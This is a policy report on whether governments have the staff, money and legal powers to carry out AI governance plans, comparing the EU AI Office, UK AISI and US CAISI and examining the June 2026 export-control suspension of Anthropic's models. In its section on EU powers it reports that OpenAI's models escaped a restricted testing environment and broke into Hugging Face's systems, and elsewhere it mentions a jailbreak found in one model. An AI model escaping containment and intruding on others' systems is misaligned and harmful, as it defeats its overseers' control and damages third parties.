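# Government capacity as a precondition for AI governance plans

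## What state capacity is and what AI governance plans ask of it

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it has decided. The term comes from political science and economics, and it mostly covers routine work such as collecting income tax, counting the population, inspecting factories and paying pensions to the right people. AI governance covers the laws, agencies and international arrangements through which people try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Nearly every AI governance proposal requires state capacity because it gives some government a task, such as reading safety reports, finding smuggled chips or sending out payments. A proposal that seems sound may depend on an office that barely exists.

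This report uses several AI terms throughout. Alignment means getting an AI system to act as the people responsible for it intend, which is hard because developers train these systems on data rather than writing their behaviour line by line. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model, which in practice means thousands of specialised chips in data centres.

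### Capacity, authority, will and restraint

A government may fail to act on AI because it lacks capacity, authority or political will. Capacity is the staff, money, information and working procedures it needs to act. Authority is the legal power to act, which a state can have without any staff to use it. Political will is the readiness of those in charge to use the capacity and authority they have. The remedies for these problems have little in common. A government that lacks authority needs a new statute rather than more engineers, and even a new statute won't help if the president would rather not enforce it.

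Restraint is a separate dimension and means the limits on abuse, such as courts that can overrule an agency, legislatures that can question it, and rules on what officials may do with what they learn. A state with capacity, authority and will but no restraint can do a great deal, including serious harm.

The US government's AI testing office shows that expertise can be in one part of a government while the authority and the will to act are in another. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as small but with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models. But nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department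 used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have done its testing days earlier, but on Transformer's account the results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026).

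CAISI's capacity is also limited. Transformer puts its funding for the year at about $15 million and says that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, from November 2026, puts CAISI's funding at $10 million, one-eighth of AISI's, probably because Transformer counts a loan. By then CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader, and had stopped publishing its research. AISI has no direct regulatory powers, but it appears to have more influence within its government than CAISI does, partly because of who works there (its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI). Influence can partly substitute for authority, at least while a government's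 leaders want the advice.

### Three accounts of what a capable state is

*The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) distinguishes two meanings of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out decisions across its whole territory. Mann illustrates the difference with the Red Queen from *Alice*, who can have anyone beheaded if they are standing in front of her but has trouble once they are out of sight. Modern capitalist democracies have weak despotic power but very strong infrastructural power, which lets them tax income at source and enforce a decision almost anywhere within a day.

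*What Is Governance?* (Fukuyama 2013) defines governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not the government is democratic. Fukuyama deliberately leaves aside whether the government's goals are good. He argues that how well a government carries out its goals depends on its capacity (its resources and the professionalism of its officials) and on autonomy, which is how much discretion politicians give those officials. The right amount of autonomy depends on capacity, because incompetent or self-dealing appointees do harm when they have discretion.

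In *The Origins of State Capacity* (2009), the economists Besley and Persson treat capacity as a ceiling on policy. Fiscal capacity limits what a government can tax. If people can earn a share 1 − τ of their income in an informal sector that the tax office can't reach, the tax rate t cannot exceed τ. Legal capacity (courts, judges, property registers) similarly limits how reliably the state can enforce contracts. In their two-period model, government spending on either kind of capacity in the first period raises the ceiling only in the second.

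These accounts answer somewhat different questions, but together they rule out some common mistakes. Mann's distinction implies that a government's ability to issue a startling order, as in June 2026, is little evidence that it can supervise an industry week after week. Fukuyama notes that the United States raised far more tax in both world wars than it does in peacetime, so a low tax take can reflect a lack of will rather than a weak tax office. He also points out that capacity varies enormously between agencies of the same government (Brazilians speak of "islands of excellence"), which is one reason to be careful with indexes that give a whole country one score. And if Besley and Persson are right about timing, a legislature can't create capacity on the day it needs it, so an office that has to judge a dangerous model next year will depend on hiring decisions made before then.

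### The four kinds of plan

Plans to regulate developers put duties on the companies that train frontier models. Alignment regulation, one part of this, requires developers to test, document and limit their models so that they act as intended. The American states have moved first. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as Ramzanali and Lenhart summarise them, require the biggest of these companies to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to state officials. An Illinois law will soon require developers to hire independent auditors. Federal proposals include compulsory testing before release and an industry body like FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers and is itself overseen by a government agency. A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have CAISI license the auditors.

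Chip control, or compute governance, regulates the hardware. Software is easy to copy, whereas an advanced chip is a physical object that someone has to make, sell, ship and install, and that an inspector can examine. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* compares the idea to the way states license laboratories that handle hazardous substances. The best-known version so far, the US export controls that limit China's access to high-performance chips, is narrower. Under such a scheme, officials decide which chips to restrict, license or refuse each sale, verify the buyer's identity, and pursue smugglers when chips turn up elsewhere. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of Congress from both parties pushed for stricter controls in the year-end defence bill after the November 2026 elections.

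An international agreement would commit states not to build or use certain kinds of AI, or to build them only under certain conditions. Just Security suggests an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which rests on a bargain that gives countries access to the peaceful uses of nuclear technology in exchange for a promise not to make weapons with it. The AI version would need prohibitions, most obviously on weaponised AI and AI that nobody can contain. It would also need verification, which means checking whether parties do what they promised. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, calls for the United States to speed up work on verification technology now, so that governments that do not trust each other could later make a deal.

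Benefit sharing responds to the possibility that AI will bring enormous profits to a few companies while many people lose income. Proposals differ in how they raise the money (for example, through a tax on profits or a public shareholding in the companies) and in who receives it (for example, every resident, displaced workers or people in other countries). The administrative steps are much the same for all of them. A government has to define the profits in question, find out where they arise, collect its share, keep a list of eligible recipients and pay them.

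### The four tasks

The plans rely on the same four tasks: finding out, judging, compelling and paying. A duty to report safety incidents shows how these tasks differ.

Company reports give the state some information, but officials also need to find out about incidents that a company did not report or did not notice. For that they need other sources, such as inspections or employees who can speak up safely. Getting this information may be harder for AI than for earlier technologies. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, contrasts AI with the early internet, which grew out of publicly funded research, so the state could see where the technology was going. Industry produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024. Kim adds that developers themselves do not fully understand what their models can do. If so, even an honest report may leave out important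 information. Collecting information can also build state capacity. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy recommendations, favours reporting rules partly because governments would gain expertise by handling the reports.

Next, someone has to judge whether the report shows the model doing something dangerous or something that only looks bad in a log. This takes people who could have written the report themselves, and they can earn far more at the companies they would be judging. If officials conclude that the model should come off the market and the company disagrees, the state has to be able to compel it. For that, the state needs a legal power that covers the case, lawyers who can defend its use in court, and a penalty large enough that the company would rather comply. All of this is legal capacity in roughly Besley and Persson's sense, though they had contracts and collateral in mind.

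Paying hardly matters for incident reports, beyond the wages of the people who read them, but it is the whole point of benefit sharing. "Paying" here includes both collecting money and distributing it. A state may be good at collecting money but bad at getting it to people who have no bank account or appear on no register.

The table shows roughly which plans depend on which tasks. The grades are judgements based on the steps above, not measurements.

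| Plan | Finding out | Judging | Compelling | Paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation of developers | Heavily: what models can do and what has gone wrong | Heavily: whether a model is safe enough | Heavily: changes to a model, or its withdrawal | Little |
| Chip control | Heavily: where chips are and who uses them | Partly: which chips and buyers to restrict | Heavily: licences, seizures, prosecutions | Little |
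| International agreement | Heavily: what the other parties are doing | Heavily: whether an oddity is a breach | Heavily at home; abroad a state can only press | Partly, where shared benefits are in the bargain |
| Benefit sharing | Partly: profits and recipients | Partly: which profits count, who qualifies | Heavily: collecting from companies that resist | Heavily |

Each cell does not show separately the earlier questions of capacity, authority and will. For example, a tax office may be able to audit an AI company but have no right to see the accounts of the company's foreign subsidiary.

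### Where people disagree

Some writers think that state capacity is the bottleneck. Mary Ellen Callahan's Federal News Network commentary, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), calls for rebuilding the government's expertise immediately. Pahlka (2024) takes a broader view, in which the diminished capacity of the advanced democracies lies behind crises as different as the Covid response and the failure to build green infrastructure; AI places further demands on that capacity. The worry also appears on the political right, where the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) asks Congress to give CAISI more money and more leverage over other agencies, and to protect its work from political turnover. Ramzanali and Lenhart apply the complaint most directly to the plans themselves. They argue that recent state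 laws, federal orders and a draft bill from Anthropic would all make sense as additions to a regime run by a public body with deep technical and legal skills, but that the United States has no such regime.

Others reply that governments could do much more with the capacity they have but choose not to. A reader's comment on *The AI Adoption Gap*, an essay on preparing the US government for advanced AI, says that a lack of will, not of competence, holds back good AI rules. Just Security, writing while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, found that those with the most leverage over AI were the least interested in regulating it. Newer evidence suggests that the lack of will is concentrated in particular places. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, cites polling in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they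 slow development. He thinks a bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. The president could still veto it, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

The June episode provides some support for both views. The administration moved fast once it wanted to, which seems to count against the view that capacity is missing. But it had to rely on a law written for exports, its testers had little say, and the order lasted only weeks, which suggests that it lacked more than will. The two views also call for different work. If will is missing, a bigger testing office will produce reports for people who don't read them. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* suggests a middle course, preparing governments for a crisis while interest is low, on the assumption that interest will return.

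The remaining position is that a strong state is itself the danger. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects governments to bring frontier AI under the control of their security services and fears that this could create a self-entrenching concentration of power. People who hold this view can point to a dispute that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, recounts in Mounk's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. Anthropic would not drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, a designation it normally keeps for companies such as Huawei. Mann had already written in 1984 that growing infrastructural power makes despotic power over individuals and marginal groups more likely. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that the remedy lies partly in how legislators write the law, since rules that only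 work with a cooperative executive break when the executive changes. One can share this worry and still want a more capable state. Fist and colleagues list state capacity among their seven areas for action, but they also reject any new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused.

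## Supervising frontier developers

Most supervision is routine work. Officials have to know who is training which models, obtain documents and access, test the models, judge the developer's argument that a model is safe, order changes if that argument fails, and impose penalties that hold up in court. These steps depend on one another, because an office that cannot test models will find few grounds for a fine, and test results achieve little unless someone can order changes.

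The European Union is the fullest example, because it has broad legal powers over frontier developers but only a few dozen specialists to use them. Its AI Act, in force since 2024, covers both AI systems in sensitive uses and general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the developers of these models through its AI Office. The developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity: to request documents (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92) and require the developer to act (Article 93). The Commission can also fine developers under Article 101.

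### Knowing who is training what

A supervisor needs a rule for which developers are covered, a requirement that those developers come forward, and a way to find those that don't. Most laws base the rule on training compute, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the thresholds. In the EU, basic duties start at 10²³ operations and the heaviest ones at 10²⁵, the level at which the AI Act treats a model as posing "systemic risk". A developer whose model will fall into that class must notify the AI Office without delay, according to EUbusiness. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act start at 10²⁶ operations and apply only to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million.

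It is hard to establish which developers a compute threshold covers. CSIS used estimates from Epoch AI, a research group, and found three models above 10²⁶ operations in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. On that count, the California and New York laws would cover only xAI and OpenAI. They would miss Anthropic, even though its Mythos model led the White House to consider reviewing models before release. The estimates may well be wrong, since Epoch works from outside the companies. A supervisor therefore needs the legal power to demand compute records and a few engineers who can tell whether the records are plausible.

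A fixed compute threshold will also miss dangerous models if developers learn to build them with less compute. The AI Office can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk on its own authority, but this only helps if its staff are watching smaller developers. An early draft of SB 53 included a weaker provision that would have let California's attorney general report the problem to the legislature, which would then have had to pass a new law, but legislators removed it.

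### Getting documents and access

Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documents that the Act obliges a developer to keep, and anything else it needs to assess compliance. If the documents are not enough, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists raises an alert, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through an API (the interface through which other software uses the model) or to the source code. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that draft procedural rules extended this access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and to the servers that host it. Obtaining documents and access requires lawyers who can write a request that will withstand a legal challenge, engineers who know what to ask for, and secure machines for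 whatever the company hands over.

The AI Office moved quickly, sending its first requests for information in August 2026, probably on the 24th. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who writes as a representative of model developers. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) reported on the requests on the 26th in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

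A request is a preliminary step and may lead to nothing. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that a Commission spokesman told AFP that companies had already had to hand over information, but he would not give details. It also reports that the EU waited months to test Mythos after the United States restricted its export, and that an EU official conceded this could happen again. Extra staff in Brussels would not have shortened that wait, because another government controlled the access.

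How early the powers apply is also disputed. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a restricted testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that found the breach hard to classify under the Act, which generally exempts testing before release. Four members of the European Parliament call this a gap that leaves Europeans unprotected. The Commission replies that it can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Nobody has tested that reading in court. Until someone does, the office may be able to read a developer's safety plan but be unsure of its authority over experiments that go wrong.

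### Testing

To test a frontier model, a government needs people who can draw out the model's most dangerous abilities and enough computing power to run it many times. Testing has become more laborious as companies turn models into agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher interviewed by the Associated Press, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Checking whether it booked the right flight used to be enough, but an agent can make a serious mistake along the way and still get the right result, and testers will find the mistake only if they examine every step. He says there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world.

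Reports differ on how many people the EU has to supervise frontier developers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had told Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) describes an expansion by 38 people on the eve of enforcement. If all 38 had joined the safety unit, it would have had nearly 80 people by the autumn, but the New York Times still counted about 40 in late September, so the 38 and the 40 may be largely the same people.

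The office has struggled to grow. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year. AFP's figure in October 2026 was still about 125, and even Virkkunen's higher figure may fall short of the plan. Recent advertisements offered lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the leading companies can easily earn seven figures. Recruitment takes months, and some candidates take other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, and the office faces pressure to balance nationalities. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty in autumn 2025. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules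 and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

Those who want a bigger office mostly ask for several times the current number of specialists. Pour Demain, a think tank whose report Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That is four times the safety unit's current staff, though the compliance unit already does some of the supervising. (The 2025 hiring plan also implied 160 people, but for the whole office.) The German lawmaker Axel Voss wants at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units.

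The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows that a government can hire faster. In August 2025 it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. It can pay above normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, and its founders freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. Transformer found at least two people who had moved there from the AI Office that year. However, AISI has no legal power over developers.

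The American centre (CAISI, now renamed CAISSI) has neither the money nor the legal power to supervise frontier developers. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has since filled in. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its test results. OpenAI, one of the companies it tests, asked policymakers to give the centre more money. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House has asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. That might give the centre more influence, or it might give political appointees a way to soften its findings. Outsiders have little way to tell which while the test results remain unpublished.

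| Body | People | Money | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | About 125 to over 140; roughly 40 on safety | €46.5 million | Can demand documents and access, order changes and fine |
| UK AISI | About 250; 90 technical (August 2025) | £100 million at its start | None; companies cooperate voluntarily |
| US CAISSI | Less than a third of AISI's staff | About $10 million a year | None; companies cooperate voluntarily |

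The EU and UK figures are starting budgets that Transformer takes from the Center for Future Generations, so they are not directly comparable with the annual US figure. CAISI's voluntary arrangements cover the main developers. CSIS lists pre-release testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. In June 2026 the administration considered a compulsory system but settled on a voluntary one.

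### Judging the safety argument

A developer's safety case involves many decisions that no test can settle. Someone at the company decides what "safe" means for this model, which evaluation counts as conclusive, and when to stop testing. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office can't properly see these decisions because the law doesn't require developers to disclose them as decisions. Access to the model won't reveal them either. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make each choice visible without prescribing what it should be. She also mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside the companies, where they could presumably watch staff make some of these choices.

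The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how developers can meet their duties, leaves some judgments to the developers themselves. It generally requires outside evaluation of the most capable models, but a developer can skip this if its new model is similar to one already considered safe, or if it can't find suitable experts. An official who wants to challenge a claim of similarity has to know both models well.

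The Code helps the office decide which developers to watch most closely. Under the Commission's guidelines, signatories receive more trust and other developers should expect more requests for information. This is sensible for a small office, as long as signing the Code is good evidence that a developer is careful. Meta is the most prominent developer that has not signed.

### Ordering a change and making a fine stick

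Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk or, in the worst case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold a structured dialogue in which the developer offers commitments, and it can then make these legally binding. Agreeing on a remedy saves staff time by avoiding years of litigation. But officials need to know enough to judge whether the commitments are specific and would fix the problem.

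The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 per cent for withholding documents or access. But the text of Article 101 in Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)* lists refusal of access alongside the other breaches, and Mondaq also applies the 3 per cent ceiling to unanswered requests. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then review the fine in full, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*.

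The economics of crime supplies a simple test of whether such a fine deters. If p is the chance of a sanction, F the fine and G what the company gains by breaking the rule, the fine deters a company that weighs costs against benefits only if

p × F > G.

An illustrative developer with a turnover of €40 billion faces a maximum fine of €1.2 billion. If it would gain €200 million by releasing a model before finishing its safety tests, the chance of that fine must exceed one in six (200/1,200) for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain.

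To impose a fine, the office has to get the documents, find the problem, judge it correctly, decide to proceed and win in court. If each of these five steps works 70 per cent of the time (again an illustrative figure) and they are independent, the chance of a fine is about 16.8 per cent, just above the one in six needed. At 60 per cent per step, the chance falls to about 7.8 per cent, and the fine would have to be nearly €2.6 billion, more than twice the legal maximum. Independence is probably too pessimistic an assumption, because an office that is good at one step tends to be good at the next. Even so, moderate weakness at every step can make a large fine too unlikely to be effective.

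The example's other assumptions favour the regulator. The Commission must weigh the gravity and duration of a breach and keep the fine proportionate, so few fines will reach the maximum. If the fine were €300 million, the chance of a sanction would have to exceed two in three to deter a breach. If the gain is €1.2 billion or more, which is conceivable when companies are racing for customers, even a certain fine will not deter. The threat to restrict or withdraw a model then matters more, because the 3 per cent ceiling does not limit the revenue a company could lose. The formula also does not account for a developer that honestly believes its model is safe.

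Whether the Commission uses these powers depends partly on political will. The nearest precedent is its enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. It opened proceedings against X within months and against other platforms soon after, but imposed no fines in the first year. Probes under several EU laws have since produced fines worth billions of dollars, so the Commission can see a case against an American technology company through. But its platform team was larger than the AI Office's and had experience from competition cases. The fines also angered the US government, and the EU official who spoke to AFP admitted that the bloc may hesitate to use its full powers against American AI companies because Europe depends on American technology.

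### Why the EU delayed its high-risk rules

The part of the AI Act that relies most on national governments has gone worse. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or works inside medical devices. The duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. The amending law left the duties and the powers over general-purpose models in place.

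One explanation for the delay is that preparations for enforcing the Act were incomplete. The Commission's original proposal tied the delay to the availability of technical standards and of bodies that could certify products. Member states also had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act, but ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025) found that only seven of the 27 had done so a month later. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek newspaper's account of reporting by Politico, says that in November 2026 six countries (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia) still had no authority and ten more had made only a provisional choice.

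The other explanation is pressure from industry and its political allies. According to Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*, companies and lawmakers had been calling on the EU to "stop the clock", and Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, joined them in September 2025. That month a Commission official said an overall moratorium was "not on the table". The proposal to delay the high-risk rules came in November. During the negotiations Siemens wanted an end to "double regulation", according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. EDRi's *Open Letter* (2025), signed by 31 civil society groups, accused the Commission of cheering governments on as they missed their deadlines.

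Unreadiness and industry lobbying are compatible explanations, and each seems to account for a different part of what happened. Unreadiness is well documented, and lobbying can't explain all of it. The same governments also held up a €30 billion programme for AI computing centres that they wanted, because they had not finished their own budget procedures. But naming a regulator takes far less expertise than testing a model, so being fifteen months late in naming one suggests low priority more than inability. Lobbying better explains why the EU chose to move the deadline. It could have kept the date and taken the late governments to court, as the German lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky has since asked the Commission to do. Companies that wanted a delay could point to the missing authorities, and governments had less reason to hurry if they expected one.

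The omnibus left the frontier rules alone, but this is weak evidence against the lobbying explanation, since a manufacturer such as Siemens cares more about rules for AI in its products. The law also added to the AI Office's work by giving it sole supervision of AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and of those built into very large online platforms.

### American state laws and the courts

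In the United States, the binding rules for frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53 leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general, who can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, while the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports. New York's RAISE Act also relies on the attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois' SB 315 requires outside audits, which should give officials there an independent report to start from.

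Attorneys general have experienced litigators but usually few people who could test a frontier model. They will depend heavily on what developers disclose and on employees who speak up, and the final RAISE Act leaves out the whistleblower protections that SB 53 has. The penalties are also far smaller than the EU's. A $1 million penalty, even if certain, would not deter a developer that stood to gain €200 million, as in the example above. These laws probably work more through publicity, since a company that breaks its own published safety framework embarrasses itself in front of customers, investors and courts. State officials may also have to defend the laws in court, because a presidential order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also outlined limits on federal funding for states with laws the administration considers onerous.

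A federal regulator would have a different legal problem, because courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. They had done so since 1984 under a doctrine called Chevron deference, which the Supreme Court ended in June 2024 in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. Institute for Law & AI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (2024), written shortly before the ruling, explains the difference with a case about electric motors. The Department of Energy could set standards for "small electric motors", and manufacturers objected when it included motors of up to three horsepower. The department won under Chevron because its reading was reasonable. Without Chevron, the judge decides which reading is best and gives weight to the agency's view only as far as the judge finds it persuasive.

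The end of Chevron deference would hamper AI regulation more than regulation in most fields, because agencies would often have to apply old statutes to systems that no legislator had imagined. The Federal Trade Commission's power over "unfair or deceptive" practices, for example, dates from 1938. In the deterrence formula, the change lowers the chance that a sanction survives in court. It also raises the cost of each rule, since an agency needs more lawyers to defend it. Congress can fix much of this through drafting. If a statute expressly gives an agency discretion to define "frontier model", a court will ask only whether the agency stayed within that discretion. Chevron concerned federal agencies, so its end does not directly weaken a state attorney general who enforces state law in state court.

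### Whether a small expert team is enough

One reply to these staffing figures is that frontier AI is unusually easy to supervise, because only a handful of companies can afford to train the largest models, whereas a tax office has millions of taxpayers to check. By Epoch's count, about eighteen models are above the systemic-risk threshold, so the AI Office's 40 safety specialists amount to roughly two people per model.

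The reply is fairly convincing for testing. AISI has become a respected tester with about 90 technical staff, and a few excellent people with good access will probably learn more than a large office without it. But AISI has more than twice as many technical staff as the EU's safety unit, and it does not have to enforce anything. The AI Office has well over 100 responsibilities, and companies across three continents replied to its first requests alone.

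Suppose testing and reading for each of the eighteen models takes one full-time person, and each contested case against a developer takes ten. A unit of 40 can test every model and fight two cases, which uses 38 people. A third case would force it to stop testing some models or to drop a case. Once the unit is busy with two cases, the chance of a sanction therefore falls for all developers, and they can work this out themselves. Borrowed staff would help. The Commission can call on its 60-member scientific panel and has put out tenders for technical help, including the evaluation of agents, and lawyers from its competition department know how to defend a large fine. But only the Commission's political leadership can decide to open the third case.

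## Stopping a model and protecting its weights

The AI Office's procedures take months, but a dangerous model may require action within hours. Many alignment plans therefore also expect the state to halt a model, by taking it off the market or stopping its training, and to protect the trained model's weights from foreign intelligence services.

A pause meant to buy time for safety research needs both. Suppose the leading developer stops for P months while a rival that is L months behind carries on. The rival catches up after L months, so

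time gained ≤ min(P, L).

If a pause lasts twelve months and the lead is nine months, for example, researchers get at most nine months. If a foreign service copies the weights on the first day, the lead shrinks to the few weeks it might take to get the copy running. If the state cannot make the developer stop, the developer decides how long the pause lasts.

### The order of June 2026

The US government has halted a frontier model once. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable came with strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos went to vetted organisations that search their own software for weaknesses. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either one.

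Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department has often sent such letters to chip firms about particular Chinese customers. Lutnick's letter covered foreigners everywhere, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as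 China and Russia.

Both grounds were doubtful. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also counted using the model over the internet as an export, although it had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the sponsors think Commerce lacks that power now. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the letter's legal ground "very shaky" in an interview for *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

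Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Officials told reporters that it was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Amazon researchers had found one in Fable, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a White House call about something else. At least five other companies phoned officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

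Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) pressed for emergency controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China.

Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) gives two conflicting accounts of what happened on 12 June. A White House official says the administration spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate. A person close to the company denies this and says the administration gave it only a 90-minute deadline, with no details of the threat. The letter arrived at 5.21 that afternoon. By about ten that evening, Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign.

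### Whether the government could judge what it had ordered

The order came little more than a day after Jassy's call, but it is much less clear that the government understood the danger. Officials told Politico that they had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had proof. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed nothing special. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tried could do that too.

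Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the government has not published its own evaluation. But Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the response was far out of proportion. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions people routinely ask when defending their systems. More than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter asking for the order to end and for a new way of assessing AI risk, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

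The government had also reviewed Fable before its release, and a source close to Anthropic told Axios that officials had not objected. Within three days they went from no objection to an emergency shutdown based on an outside tip. Either the review missed something serious or the shutdown was excessive, and both possibilities raise doubts about the government's ability to judge models.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the decision in July at a congressional hearing covered by S&P Global (2026). He said it rested on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. Other departments had not reviewed the order, and Kessler said the law did not require them to. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said this was the job of the testing office, CAISI. But Transformer reported that CAISI's results had little influence. If both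 accounts are right, the bureau with the legal power had no evaluators of its own, and CAISI's evaluators had little say in the decision.

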